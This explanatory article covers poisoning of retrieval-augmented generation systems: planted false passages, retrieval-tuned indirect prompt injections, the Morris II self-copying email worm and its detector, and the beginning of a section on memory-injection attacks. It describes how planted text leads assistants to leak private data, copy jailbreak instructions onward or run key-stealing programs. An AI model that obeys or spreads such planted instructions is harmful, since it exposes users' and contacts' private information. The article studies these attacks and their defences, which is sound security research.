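# Self-replicating instructions, split payloads and synonym manipulation in retrieval-augmented generation

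## How stored text reaches a language model's prompt

A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system searches a store of documents, called a knowledge base, and places the most relevant passages in a language model's prompt beside the user's question. On its own, the model can draw only on its training data, which stops at a fixed date and leaves out private material such as a company's files. Search engines that write summaries, company help desks and email assistants use RAG.

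Retrieval-augmented generation lets an operator update a system's knowledge by editing documents, without retraining the model. It also gives anyone who can write to the document store some influence over the answers. Besides single false documents, researchers have studied text that leads a model to copy it back into the store, harmful content split across several documents, and synonym swaps that change what a search ranks highly or what a filter lets through. All of these attacks depend on how stored text reaches the prompt.

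### From document to prompt

Suppose a company adds its travel policy to a knowledge base. Before any employee asks a question, the system splits the document into chunks, often of a few hundred words, because its embedding model accepts only short inputs. The model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts of similar meaning tend to lie close together. The open embedding models used in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, a USENIX Security 2026 paper by Chang, Bao and colleagues, produce lists of 768 to 4,096 numbers. One of them, Contriever, reads at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. The system stores the embeddings in an index, a database built to find nearby lists quickly.

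From this point on, the system ranks chunks, or passages, not whole documents. The embedding of a paragraph on page thirty reflects only the text of its own chunk, so the other pages do not affect its rank.

The second half of the route begins when an employee types a question. Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025) formalize it in *RAG Security and Privacy*. The system embeds the question $q$, compares it with the stored embeddings of the knowledge base $\mathcal{D}$, and retrieves the $k$ highest-ranked passages (the top-k), $D_q$. It joins these to the question to form an augmented query $q' = (q, D_q)$, and the language model $\mathcal{G}$ produces the answer $y = \mathcal{G}(q')$. In their scheme, poisoning occurs well before the question arrives, at the step where documents become stored vectors.

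The system joins retrieved passages to the question in a prompt with limited room. Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe this assembly step as a weak point that researchers have explored too little, because the order of passages, the cutting of long ones and the displacement of one by another all affect which evidence the model can use.

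### Similarity and the top-k

Ranking passages by the similarity of embeddings is known as dense retrieval. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

$$\text{sim}(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The dot product $u \cdot v$ multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The length of $u$, written $\|u\|$, is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A value of 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

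As a simplified example, suppose each embedding has three numbers. The question "How do I claim my train fare?" has the embedding $q = (1, 2, 2)$, whose length is $\sqrt{1+4+4} = 3$, and the store holds three passages.

| Passage | Embedding | Length | Dot product with $q$ | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: how to file a travel claim | (0, 3, 4) | 5 | 14 | 14/15 ≈ 0.93 |
| B: which fares the company refunds | (2, 2, 1) | 3 | 8 | 8/9 ≈ 0.89 |
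| C: canteen opening hours | (6, 2, 3) | 7 | 16 | 16/21 ≈ 0.76 |

With $k = 2$, passages A and B enter the prompt and C does not. A system that ranks by the bare dot product would put C first with 16 and A second with 14, because C's embedding is long even though it points the wrong way. *CamoDocs* (2026), a paper on poisoning, describes both measures as standard. They produce the same ranking only where the embedding model scales every embedding to the same length, as many do.

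In this example, a planted fourth passage would replace B among the retrieved passages under cosine similarity if its score exceeded 0.89. The number of other passages in the store does not matter if they all score lower.

### Why retrieved text can act as an instruction

The model receives the augmented query as a single sequence of tokens, with the operator's standing instructions, the employee's question and the retrieved passages one after another. It computes each next token from all the tokens before it. Conventional software can send a command and its data through separate channels, so that a customer's name never runs as code, but a prompt carries instructions and data in the same channel. Developers can put headings or markers around the retrieved passages, but these are also tokens in the sequence. Whether the model treats the marked text only as data depends on its training, and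 no part of the software enforces that treatment.

Developers tune chat models to follow instructions, and an instruction inside a document looks much like one from a user. In experiments by Chang and colleagues, instruction-tuned models were generally more likely than their base versions to carry out a planted command, and larger models were no more resistant.

An indirect prompt injection is an instruction planted in content that a model later reads while working for someone else. The user does nothing unusual and may never see the text. Chang and colleagues cite a case from outside the laboratory, the EchoLeak exploit, in which a poisoned email extracted sensitive data with no direct interaction from the recipient.

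A planted passage can also corrupt a model's answer without containing any instructions. If the passage states a falsehood in the tone of a reference work, the model may repeat the falsehood, because RAG systems are designed to use retrieved passages as evidence. Even a perfect separation of instructions from data, which would stop injected commands, would therefore not stop the model from using false evidence.

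### When outputs feed later searches

The pipeline described so far searches once and answers once. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with iterative retrieval, where each search depends on what earlier ones returned. The paper surveys agentic RAG, in which a language model decides when and what to search. Suppose an employee asks which hotel the company's travel agency recommends in Oslo. The first search finds the agency's name, the model writes a new query with that name in it, and the second search finds the hotel. In the paper's notation, a working memory $\mathcal{M}_t$ starts with the question, and each retrieved observation $o_t$ is added to it, so that $\mathcal{M}_{t+1} = \mathcal{M}_t \cup o_t$. The model chooses each action based on the current memory.

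A planted passage that names the wrong agency therefore steers the second search towards documents that have little in common with the original question. Iteration can also hinder an attacker, because the query that reaches the index may differ from the one the user typed. Chang and colleagues watched agents reword requests before searching a mailbox. In one task with GPT-4o as the agent's model, a planted email that repeated the user's wording then reached the top five results in only 56 per cent of cases.

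This working memory lasts only as long as the task. Developers deliberately remove that limit with write-back, which stores a model's output where later retrieval can find it. *Training the Knowledge Base through Evidence Distillation and Write-Back Enrichment* (2026) describes a system that distils useful evidence into short texts, builds a second index $\mathcal{K}_{wb}$ from them, and searches it alongside the original knowledge base $\mathcal{K}$, so the working store becomes $\mathcal{K} \cup \mathcal{K}_{wb}$. Keeping the indexes separate leaves the original documents unchanged and lets the operator replace or roll back the generated texts. But the system merges results from both indexes into a single top-k when it answers, so a bad generated text is ranked on the same terms as the original documents until someone removes it.

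Many agents also write text back less visibly, by saving it to long-term memory. Mishra and colleagues describe this memory as a store of embedded past experiences that the agent searches later, much like RAG over its own history. Whatever a poisoned passage led the agent to record can therefore return days later in an unrelated conversation, even after the original passage is gone.

### The conditions an attack must meet

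An attacker needs three things to happen. The text must enter the store, a search must return it, and the model must act on it. If $s$ is the chance of the first, $r$ the chance of the second given the first, and $a$ the chance of the third given the second, the attack succeeds with probability

$$p = s \cdot r \cdot a$$

and a near-zero value for any factor defeats it. A payload (the part of planted text that carries the attacker's aim) that is spread over several documents faces a harder second condition, because one search must return all the parts it needs. Synonym substitution, the replacement of words with others of similar meaning, acts mainly on $r$, and on $s$ where a filter screens documents before the system stores them.

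A loop adds a fourth condition, which is that the system must store the output with the planted text or its effect still in it. Let $w$ be the chance of that and $n$ the number of relevant searches during the life of one stored copy. Each copy leaves on average $n \cdot r \cdot a \cdot w$ new ones. With 20 searches, $r = 0.5$, $a = 0.2$ and $w = 0.5$, this average is 1. The text spreads if the average is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1, as an infection does. The comparison is rough because copies of the same text compete for the same few places in the top-k, so growth must slow.

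Most experiments take the first condition as given and let the researcher insert the text. How realistic this is depends on the store. Anyone who knows a mailbox's address can send it a message. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study's conservative estimate that an attacker could tamper with 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia documents. The assumption is less realistic for a closed archive with a handful of trusted editors, so results from an open store are weak evidence about such an archive.

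### PoisonedRAG and the two middle conditions

*PoisonedRAG*, from USENIX Security 2025, gave the second and third conditions the names now in common use. The retrieval condition requires a planted text to rank among the top-k for the target question. The generation condition requires the model to produce the attacker's chosen answer when that text is its context. The two can conflict, since a text that only repeats the question ranks very high but contains no false claim. Zou and colleagues therefore gave each planted text two parts, one to secure the ranking and one to carry the false claim. In their black-box setting, where the attacker has no access to the retriever, the first part was the target question itself.

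They planted five such texts for each of 100 questions and measured the attack success rate (ASR), the share of trials in which the attacker achieves the stated aim. Here, an attack succeeded if the model's answer contained the attacker's chosen answer. On Natural Questions, a set of questions with a knowledge base of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages, the ASR was 97 per cent with Google's PaLM 2. They also checked the answers by hand, and for PaLM 2 their count was within one percentage point of the automatic one.

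Their comparisons on the same data separate the two conditions. They planted five texts and the system retrieved five, so the retrieval score in this table is the share of retrieved texts that were planted.

| What the planted text contained | Share of top five | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Meaningless strings tuned to rank highly | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| The false claim alone | 0.48 | 0.69 |
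| An explicit instruction that quotes the question | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| The question and the false claim | 0.96 | 0.97 |

In the first two rows, the planted text fills the prompt but does not produce the answer the attacker wants. In the third row, the false claim takes fewer than half the places on average but still succeeds most of the time. On HotpotQA, a second set of questions, the false claim without the added question took 99 per cent of the places and succeeded every time, so the added question contributed nothing there.

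The headline figure comes from a test that favoured the attacker, whose passages filled 96 per cent of the places and left the model almost no honest passage to set against them. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which ran 13 attacks and seven defences over 15 datasets, varied the number of honest passages in the knowledge base. Attacks that did well on the standard question sets weakened markedly when more texts contained the correct answer. Such texts compete for places in the top-k, and those retrieved contradict the planted claim. A heavily documented fact is therefore a much harder target than an obscure one, and a headline ASR means little without the number of honest passages that answered the same question.

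### What it takes to be retrieved

Chang and colleagues tested whether a search would return planted instructions. Earlier work on indirect prompt injection had mostly assumed that it would, for instance by having the test user ask about the latest email when that email was the malicious one. Chang and colleagues inserted one malicious text per question into 11 public collections, with 100 ordinary questions for each collection. When the text had not been prepared for retrieval, the instruction never reached the top five results in any collection. This result differs from the 0.73 in the table at least partly because the instruction in that test quoted the target question, while this one had no particular topic.

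They then put a short string in front of the instruction, chosen by automated search to raise its similarity to one target question. The attacker could send texts to the embedding model and see the resulting lists, but could not read the knowledge base or the model's internals. A string of five to ten tokens made retrieval nearly certain in seven of the collections. On the two hardest, MS MARCO and ArguAna, the retrieval rate typically passed 80 per cent with about 15 tokens. Repeating the question instead gave a rate of only around 20 per cent on ArguAna. The search cost as little as $0.21 per question at commercial prices.

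Collection size had no visible relation to the attack's success, and 8.8 million documents protected no better than 36,000. Success depended on the similarity score of the fifth-ranked legitimate passage, which corresponds to the 0.89 in the worked example. In NFCorpus, a medical collection, that score averaged about 0.64 and the attack never failed. On MS MARCO, it averaged 0.75 where the attack succeeded and 0.82 where it failed. Together with the benchmark's result, this suggests that having several good passages on every important question offers real protection.

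The attacker also needs a reasonably good guess at which embedding model the system uses. Strings tuned on OpenAI's model worked on average 74 per cent of the time across the eight models tested, but many other pairings did far worse. The tests covered only dense retrieval, so the near-perfect figures may not carry over to systems that add lexical retrieval (ranking by shared words, usually with a formula named BM25) or a second model that reorders the results.

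Three defences at the retrieval stage helped little. Rewording the user's question reduced the attack's success by less than ten percentage points on most collections, and had no effect once the attacker prepared for several wordings. A check for improbable-looking text distinguished the planted passages from the others, but a simple adaptation of the attack defeated it. Masking random tokens usually left enough of the attacker's string intact for the attack to work. Filters that compare passages with one another have a related weakness, because rewording the passages can hide their similarity.

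### Retrieved, but not always obeyed

The same text had very uneven effects once it was in the prompt. Chang and colleagues describe the ASR in plain question answering as often close to 1, but their results range from 0.1 to 1.0 across models and collections. Their ASR is stricter than the one in *PoisonedRAG* because it excludes questions for which the clean system would have given the attacker's answer anyway.

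The gap between retrieval and action was clearest in agents with tools. The researchers loaded a real mailbox from the Enron archive and planted one email for each of ten common questions, telling the agent to run a program that copied out private keys. Every search returned the planted email. A single agent built on GPT-4o ran the program in 2 to 4 per cent of trials. When several GPT-4o agents shared the work, the best version of the attack succeeded in 80 per cent. The researchers tentatively attribute this to the agent that runs code receiving only another agent's request, without the email or the user's question to judge it by. If so, $a$ depends as much on how a system divides its context as on the model, and a measurement on one design does not reliably predict the result on another.

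### Names for these attacks

Terminology in the literature is not always consistent. A self-replicating prompt, which leads a model to reproduce the prompt in its output, is usually called a worm, after the computer programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. The best-known example spreads between email assistants. Mishra and colleagues, among others, use the term "memory poisoning" for attacks on an agent's stored record of its own past.

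Corpus poisoning here means adding or altering documents in a knowledge base to change what a system retrieves or answers. Zou and colleagues use the term only for the meaningless strings in the second row of their comparison. *Humpty Dumpty* (Schuster et al., 2020) uses it for tampering with the text from which a model learns its word embeddings, so that words appear to change meaning. That attack alters the embedding model, which poisoning a knowledge base does not do.

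"Synonym poisoning" does not appear to be an established term. The survey *Robust Neural Information Retrieval* (2024) classifies the technique as a word substitution attack, which replaces a few words of a document with synonyms to raise its rank. That name goes back at least to *PRADA* (2022), which defined the Word Substitution Ranking Attack as finding, for a given query and target document, a slightly altered version of the document that a neural ranking model places higher. The closest phrase to "synonym poisoning" is the "synonym loophole" in *MEMSAD* (2026), a paper on detecting poisoned agent memories. It refers to rewording that gets text past a detector while the text keeps its place in the ranking.

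## Morris II: a self-copying message among email assistants

Morris II is an experimental computer worm written as ordinary text in an email. The email leads an assistant built on a language model to copy the email's instructions into the messages it drafts. Each recipient's assistant can then store the instructions and copy them again. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built it to test whether one planted message could spread through a network of assistants without further work by the attacker (*Here Comes The AI Worm*, 2024). They named it after the Morris worm, which a Cornell student released on the early Internet in 1988.

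### How the message travels

Suppose an attacker emails Ben, whose assistant drafts replies using his past correspondence. The assistant adds the email to its knowledge base, as it does with all his mail. A week later, Carla writes to Ben. His assistant searches for stored emails similar to hers, and the attacker's email is among the top-k results. The language model reads it and writes a reply that contains an answer to Carla, a copy of the attacker's instructions, and private details from Ben's other emails. Once the reply is sent, Carla's assistant adds it to its own knowledge base and can pass the instructions on in the same way.

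The text can also be sent in a new email if Ben gives the assistant a subject line or a short draft and asks it to write the rest. In both cases, the infected mailbox doesn't spread the text until a later task happens to retrieve the planted email.

The attacker sends only the first message. Cohen and colleagues point out that the planted text affects what the model writes but not the address the application sends it to. Ben's private details therefore go to Carla, and the attacker never sees them. The harm the researchers have in mind is embarrassment when people's confidential information reaches their acquaintances.

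*Unleashing Worms and Extracting Data* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) lists four features that expose an application to such a worm. The application accepts messages from other people, adds new messages to its store, exchanges mail with other users of the same application, and drafts that mail with retrieved text. The attacker only needs to be able to send an email, and does not need to know anything about the model, the embeddings or the contents of the mailbox. An assistant that indexes all incoming and outgoing mail by design meets two of the conditions set out earlier, because it stores both the planted text and the output that contains a copy.

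### Three functions in one text

The planted text has three parts. The first is a jailbreak, wording that gets a model to set aside its usual rules, so that it will follow the other two parts. The second is an instruction to reproduce all three parts in the model's output. The third is the payload, which in these experiments is an instruction to list private information from the other emails in the model's prompt.

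Write $j$ for the jailbreak, $c$ for the copying instruction, $m$ for the payload and $b$ for ordinary text around them. In slightly simplified form, the definition is

$$G(b_1 \,\|\, j \,\|\, c \,\|\, m) \rightarrow b_2 \,\|\, j \,\|\, c \,\|\, m \,\|\, p_2$$

where $G$ is the model, the sign $\|$ joins texts end to end, and $p_2$ is the private information that the model lists. The ordinary text and the leaked details change from one mailbox to the next, while $j$, $c$ and $m$ come out as they went in. The output of one step can therefore serve as the input of the next. In an ordinary indirect prompt injection there is no $c$, and the effect ends with a single answer.

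The jailbreak is the part most likely to fail over time, since developers keep patching models against known jailbreaks. The September 2024 paper cites an earlier finding that some jailbreaks shared on the web had persisted for more than 240 days.

### Three versions of the study

Cohen and colleagues published their results in several versions, and a figure from one may not apply to another. *Here Comes The AI Worm* is the title of both the original paper of March 2024 and a heavily rewritten revision of January 2025. *Unleashing Worms and Extracting Data*, which appeared in September 2024, has the same main worm results as the revision.

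| | March 2024 | September 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 50 from one author's account | 2,000 from 20 Enron employees | 2,000 from 20 Enron employees |
| Main models | GPT-4, Gemini Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
| Models added for one test | LLaVA (images) | GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Other content | A worm carried by an image | Extraction of stored documents; six guardrails | A detector named Virtual Donkey |

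For the image worm of March 2024, the researchers altered the picture in an advertisement so that LLaVA, an open model that reads images, classified the email as one to forward. A simple email program then acted on the classification. The attack did not depend on RAG, but it required access to the model's internals. The 2025 revision leaves images to future work.

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2025) published a peer-reviewed version, *Here Comes the AI Worm*, at the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security. They renamed the worm RAGworm and added promoting content and distributing propaganda to the harms they tested. The measurements below come from the earlier versions.

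In every version, the researchers attacked email clients they had written themselves. They name Microsoft Copilot and Gemini for Google Workspace as products with the relevant functions, but did not test the worm on them because they did not want to release it.

### A trade-off between retrieval and copying

The March 2024 experiment used a store of 50 emails, one of them planted. The researchers had the assistant answer 25 genuine emails in turn, and repeated this with ten settings for the number of stored emails in the prompt, from 5 to 50. For Gemini Pro, Cohen and colleagues report these ranges:

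| Emails in the prompt | Planted email retrieved | Text copied and data leaked, once retrieved | Spread to a new mailbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–15 | 5–10% | 100% | Once in 10–20 emails |
| 20–30 | 20–60% | 40–80% | Once in 2–5 emails |
| 35–50 | 65–100% | 0–30% | About once in 10 emails |

Including more emails in the prompt makes it more likely that the planted one is retrieved, and including all 50 makes it certain, though the model copies the planted text less reliably from a longer prompt. The message spread fastest at mid-range prompt lengths. The planted email's position among the others did not affect GPT-4, but it did affect Gemini Pro at 30 and 50 emails. GPT-4 copied the text perfectly from prompts of 5 to 10 emails. Its figures for 35 or more are hard to use because the paper gives two conflicting ranges.

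### Retrieval from the Enron mailboxes

The later versions used 50 sent and 50 received emails for each of 20 employees in the Enron archive. The researchers first varied the harmless opening of the planted email, testing five openings of 63 words each. When the system retrieved 70 per cent of a mailbox, the planted email entered the prompt 77.1 per cent of the time with an opening taken from Wikipedia's article on Enron, and 19.5 per cent of the time with a congratulatory greeting.

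These rates are less impressive when compared with chance. If the system retrieved 70 per cent of the mailbox, an email picked at random would be in the prompt 70 per cent of the time. The best opening did slightly better than that, and the greeting did far worse.

The test of five embedding models, one of which was MPNet, gave similar results. Each model indexed the email with the Wikipedia opening, and the system retrieved 60 per cent of each mailbox, so chance alone would have put the planted email in the prompt 60 per cent of the time. The actual rate was 57.1 per cent with Google's model, and 19.9, 34.7 and 34.0 per cent with the small, base and large versions of GTE, an open family of embedding models. The choice of embedding model therefore matters a good deal, but all four of these rates are below chance.

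The main test combined retrieval, copying and leakage, with 1,000 trials for each of three tasks: writing an email from a subject line, expanding a draft, and replying to a received email. With 20 emails in the prompt, all three steps succeeded in around 20 per cent of trials for drafts and for replies. The rate was lower for subject lines, which rarely contained the word "Enron" and so had little in common with the planted email. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the worm would reach a new client about once in five emails.

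That estimate depends heavily on the size of the mailbox. The twenty emails in the prompt were a fifth of those the assistant could search. In a mailbox of 10,000 emails, the planted text would have to rank in the top 0.2 per cent to enter the same prompt, and these results give no reason to think that a paragraph about the employer would rank so high. An attacker could do better by tuning the text for retrieval, as Chang and colleagues did, but their method aims each text at one expected question, while a worm has to match the varied correspondence of people the attacker has never contacted.

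### Copying over twenty hops

A worm also has to survive repeated copying. To test this, the researchers arranged the 20 employees in 50 random orders. In each order, the model, with the planted email in its prompt, wrote an email for the first employee. That output became the planted email for the second employee, and so on for 20 hops. This produced 1,000 emails for each setting.

The test always included the planted email in the prompt, so it measured copying and leakage after retrieval had succeeded. Even one changed character in the instructions counted as a failure to copy, while one private item from the other emails was enough to count as leakage.

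With 10 to 100 emails in the prompt, Gemini 1.5 Flash copied the text and leaked data in more than 90 per cent of cases up to the eleventh hop. Between the twelfth and twentieth hops, its success rate fell to 40 to 80 per cent, depending on the length of the prompt. With 10 emails in the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate stayed near 100 per cent throughout, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's ended at 64 per cent.

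A fall to 64 per cent over 20 hops corresponds to an average success rate of about 98 per cent per hop, since $0.978^{20} \approx 0.64$. These models almost always copied the planted text once it was in their context. The test assumed that the text was retrieved at every hop, but in a real network retrieval would be the less likely step.

### What the replies leaked

The leaked information was less accurate than the success rates suggest. In another 1,000 trials, the researchers narrowed the payload to email addresses and compared the addresses in Gemini 1.5 Flash's output with those in its prompt. Of the addresses listed, 26 per cent were wrong with 10 emails in the prompt and 37 per cent with 100. The model often made up a plausible address for a colleague whose name appeared in an old thread.

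The F1 score fell from 0.78 to 0.58 over the same range. This score combines precision, the share of listed addresses that are genuine, with recall, the share of genuine addresses that the model lists. The paper swaps these two definitions, but that doesn't change the F1 score. A list that includes some invented addresses still exposes the real ones.

### When copies multiply

The threshold of one new copy per copy applies between mailboxes too, with infected assistants in place of stored copies. Take an assistant that writes to 20 people whose assistants are not yet infected. For each email, suppose the chance of retrieving the planted text is 0.3, the chance that the model then copies it intact is 0.5, and the chance that the recipient's assistant stores the copy is 0.4. The average number of new infections is

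$$R = 20 \times 0.3 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 1.2$$

These values are illustrative. With $R = 1.2$, one infection leads on average to about six in the tenth generation, because $1.2^{10} \approx 6.2$. If a defence cuts the chance of copying from 0.5 to 0.4, $R$ falls to 0.96 and each generation is on average smaller than the one before. The outbreak eventually ends, after infecting an average of $1/(1-0.96) = 25$ assistants, including the first.

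A worm can die out by chance even if each infected mailbox infects more than one other on average. If each of the 20 recipients has an independent 6 per cent chance of infection ($0.3 \times 0.5 \times 0.4$), a worm that starts in one mailbox dies out about two times in three. An attacker can make this less likely by sending the first message to many people.

The calculation assumes that the three chances are independent and the same for every assistant and every email, whatever happened in earlier generations. The hop test mildly contradicts this, since copying became less reliable after the eleventh hop. The Gemini Pro results contradict it more seriously, because a long prompt raised the chance of retrieval but lowered the chance of copying. Multiplying the average retrieval rate by the average copying rate across systems with different prompt lengths can therefore give the wrong answer.

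The calculation also assumes that all 20 recipients are uninfected. Colleagues mostly write to one another, so copies within a company soon start reaching mailboxes that already contain the text. Finally, the calculation assumes that nobody notices and deletes any copies while they are spreading.

At the measured rate of one success in five emails, and with automatic storage, 20 new recipients would give $R = 4$, well above the threshold. But that rate comes from mailboxes of 100 emails. If a larger mailbox cut the rate to one in a hundred, $R$ would be 0.2.

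Assistants also differ, and a single average can hide a loop in which two groups keep infecting each other. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. Each infected agent in a well-connected group infects on average 0.75 others in its own group and 0.40 in a more isolated group. Each infected agent in the isolated group infects on average 0.45 others in its own group and 0.55 in the connected group. The text would die out within either group alone, but infections between the groups keep it spreading.

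Together, the two groups sustain the spread. One infection in the connected group leads to $1/(1-0.75) = 4$ infections there in total, and those four cause $4 \times 0.40 = 1.6$ in the isolated group. Further spread within the isolated group raises that number to $1.6/(1-0.45) \approx 2.9$, and these infections cause $2.9 \times 0.55 \approx 1.6$ new ones in the connected group. Each trip around the loop turns one infection into 1.6. A company that tested its two kinds of assistant separately would wrongly conclude that both were safe.

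### A detector that compares inputs with outputs

An infected draft repeats a long passage word for word from one of the emails the model has just read. The Virtual Donkey, a detector that Cohen and colleagues introduced in the 2025 revision, looks for this repetition by comparing each draft with every email in the prompt on three standard measures of shared wording. BLEU counts word sequences that match exactly, METEOR also accepts partial matches, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts. The detector keeps the highest score on each measure, and a small classifier uses the three scores to decide whether the draft is suspicious. This is fast and takes little compute because it needs no further call to a language model. If the draft is suspicious, the detector warns the user, who decides whether to send it.

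The researchers trained and tested the classifier on 10,000 drafts, half of them infected, and kept 30 per cent for the test. They report that it caught every infected draft (a true-positive rate of 1.0) and wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of the harmless ones (a false-positive rate of 0.015).

Half of the drafts in the test were infected, but almost none would be in ordinary use. If one draft in 10,000 is malicious, the detector catches it but also flags $9{,}999 \times 0.015 \approx 150$ harmless drafts. The odds that a given warning is false are then about 150 to 1, and users may learn to dismiss the warnings.

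The figure of 0.015 also depends on a threshold that the researchers adjusted until the detector caught every infected draft. At the default threshold, the false-positive rate was 0.028. An operator who has never seen the next worm cannot make the same adjustment, so the tests on unfamiliar worms and emails are more informative. The appendix gives these results for the detector with all three measures:

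| Test | Caught at default threshold | False alarms at default threshold | False alarms when every worm is caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same worm and email archive as in training | 100% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Payload that makes the assistant write like a cowboy | 100% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Payload that adds a phishing link | 99.3% | 1.3% | 82.2% |
| Payload that adds advertising | 99.9% | 1.6% | 87.7% |
| Twenty other jailbreaks | 98.8% | 2.6% | 48.6% |
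| Hillary Clinton's emails in place of Enron's | 93.6% | 12.3% | 86.4% |

The abstract of the revision describes the detector as robust to such changes. At the default threshold, this is fair for new payloads and new jailbreaks, but much less so for the new email archive, where about one in eight harmless drafts triggered a warning. Adjusting the threshold to catch every infected draft made the detector useless in four of the five unfamiliar settings.

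A detector can stop a worm without catching every infected draft. If it blocks a share $d$ of them, the average number of new infections falls from $R$ to $R(1-d)$, and the spread ends if this is below 1. That requires blocking just over one sixth of infected drafts when $R = 1.2$, and just over three quarters when $R = 4$. Every rate in the default column is well above three quarters. An operator could therefore accept some missed drafts in return for fewer false alarms, if users heed the warnings. The missed drafts would still leak data, but to a few people rather than a growing number.

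All of this assumes an attacker who does not adapt. The detector looks for shared wording, and a text that kept spreading in reworded form would share less of it. Cohen and colleagues did not test the detector against worms designed to evade it, and they describe it as a way to make attacks harder, not to prevent them.

### Other ways to break the cycle

Cohen and colleagues rate only access control on the knowledge base as preventing the worm outright. If an assistant stores only the emails that its user wrote, a received message never enters the store. The assistant becomes less useful, though, because it can no longer look up what other people told the user.

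The March 2024 paper proposed freezing the knowledge base, or at least keeping replies and forwarded emails out of it. Freezing keeps the worm out, but the knowledge base then goes out of date. The 2025 revision mentions two milder rules. Storing mail only from known senders would block a stranger's first message, but not the next copy, sent by a colleague's infected assistant. Storing only emails that the user has answered offers little protection where the assistant answers automatically.

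Other measures act on retrieval or copying. A minimum similarity score keeps loosely related emails out of the prompt. This would have hindered a worm that ranked no better than chance, but an attacker can respond with text that scores higher. Filters for known jailbreaks tend to miss new ones. A second language model that reviews every input and output may catch more, but each review requires an extra model call and adds a delay. The March 2024 paper also suggested rephrasing every output so that instructions are not copied word for word. That could work against text that depends on exact wording, but a model could still follow a faithful paraphrase of an instruction.

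Cohen and colleagues judge that rate limits do nothing against the worm. They mean a cap on how many queries one user can make, which hinders an attacker who probes a chatbot hundreds of times. A worm spreads through the normal use of many mailboxes, each well under any such cap. A different measure would limit how many people an assistant may write to. In the illustrative calculation, lowering that number from 20 to 16 would reduce $R$ to 0.96. A daily limit alone would not have this effect, because the assistant would still reach the same 20 people over more days. It would help only if someone removed the planted text in the meantime.

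Size limits have a similar weakness. Cohen and colleagues consider a cap on the length of incoming text, which would stop long jailbreaks but also block legitimate long emails, and attackers could respond by writing shorter jailbreaks. A cap on output length would target the copying step more directly, because an infected draft has to hold a reply, the instructions and the leaked data. That cap would have to be tight, because Gemini Pro could write at most 2,048 tokens in the March 2024 experiment and, with short prompts, still copied the text every time.

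Human review is the last barrier. The copied instructions and leaked data are visible in the draft, and a user who reads it before sending will probably notice a list of private details under a routine reply. Attackers can hide the instructions in invisible characters, but according to the 2025 revision, the leaked data would remain visible. Review fails when users are tired or have come to trust the assistant, and a system that sends replies automatically has no review.

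### What "zero-click" requires

Cohen and colleagues call Morris II a zero-click worm because the recipient does not have to open an attachment or follow a link. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that after the email arrives, the application must still index, retrieve and process it automatically. In some of the tested tasks, a person also has to ask for a draft and send it. The worm needs no human action if the assistant replies to all mail on its own, but it depends on a careless user at every hop if the assistant only suggests drafts.

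The same assessment classes the study as evidence that such a worm is feasible, not that one has spread uncontrolled on public email systems. The experiments support that reading. Several widely used models of 2024 copied such a text many times and leaked data as they did so. But the researchers placed the planted email in every mailbox, kept the mailboxes small, wrote the client software and simulated the sending, so no copy had to pass from one person's account to another's through a commercial product with its own filters.

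Before publication, the researchers reported the work to OpenAI and Google. Google classified the finding as intended behaviour in January 2024, and its red team then asked for a meeting to discuss the impact on Gemini. In the March 2024 paper, the researchers predicted that worms of this kind would appear in real products within a few years, perhaps two or three.

How often newer models would copy the original text remains an open question. *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) re-examined the worm using Falcon3, an open model released in December 2024. It plotted the embedding of the worm's text among those of Hillary Clinton's emails, and the worm lay close to messages about Libya. It also compared how the model processed the worm and an ordinary email. These analyses do not measure how often copies survive.

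Other researchers have since attacked assistants with more powers. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) reports an attack on Google's Gemini in which instructions in an email's subject line made the assistant open a web address containing the subject of another of the user's emails. This sent the second email's subject to an outside server, whereas the data leaked by Morris II never reached the attacker. The paper also describes a worm built on the same method, which would collect a victim's contacts and email them the same instructions, but only as a possible extension.

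Two papers from 2026 report worms among AI agents that can edit files and run programs. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) credits Morris II with showing that such spread is feasible, and describes a worm that passes between different agent frameworks through files, without human action. *AgentWorm* (2026) tested OpenClaw, a widely deployed agent framework, in an isolated network. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the full attack succeeded in 63 per cent of 2,250 trials across five models. These agents kept the planted text in a startup file, so it persisted inside each agent without depending on a similarity search. When the text travelled only as messages between models, its meaning degraded, and it lasted an average of three hops in tests capped at five.

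## Trojan Hippo: injected instructions in an agent's memory

Trojan Hippo is an attack on AI assistants that remember earlier conversations. The attacker sends one email containing an instruction, which the assistant saves to its memory. The instruction has no visible effect until the user mentions something private. The assistant then emails the user's message to the attacker. *Trojan Hippo* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026) tested the attack on a simulated email assistant. The name refers to the Trojan horse and the hippocampus, the brain region responsible for long-term memory. Unlike Morris II, which spread from mailbox to mailbox, this attack needs only one account and sends the stolen data to the attacker.

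### What the attacker controls

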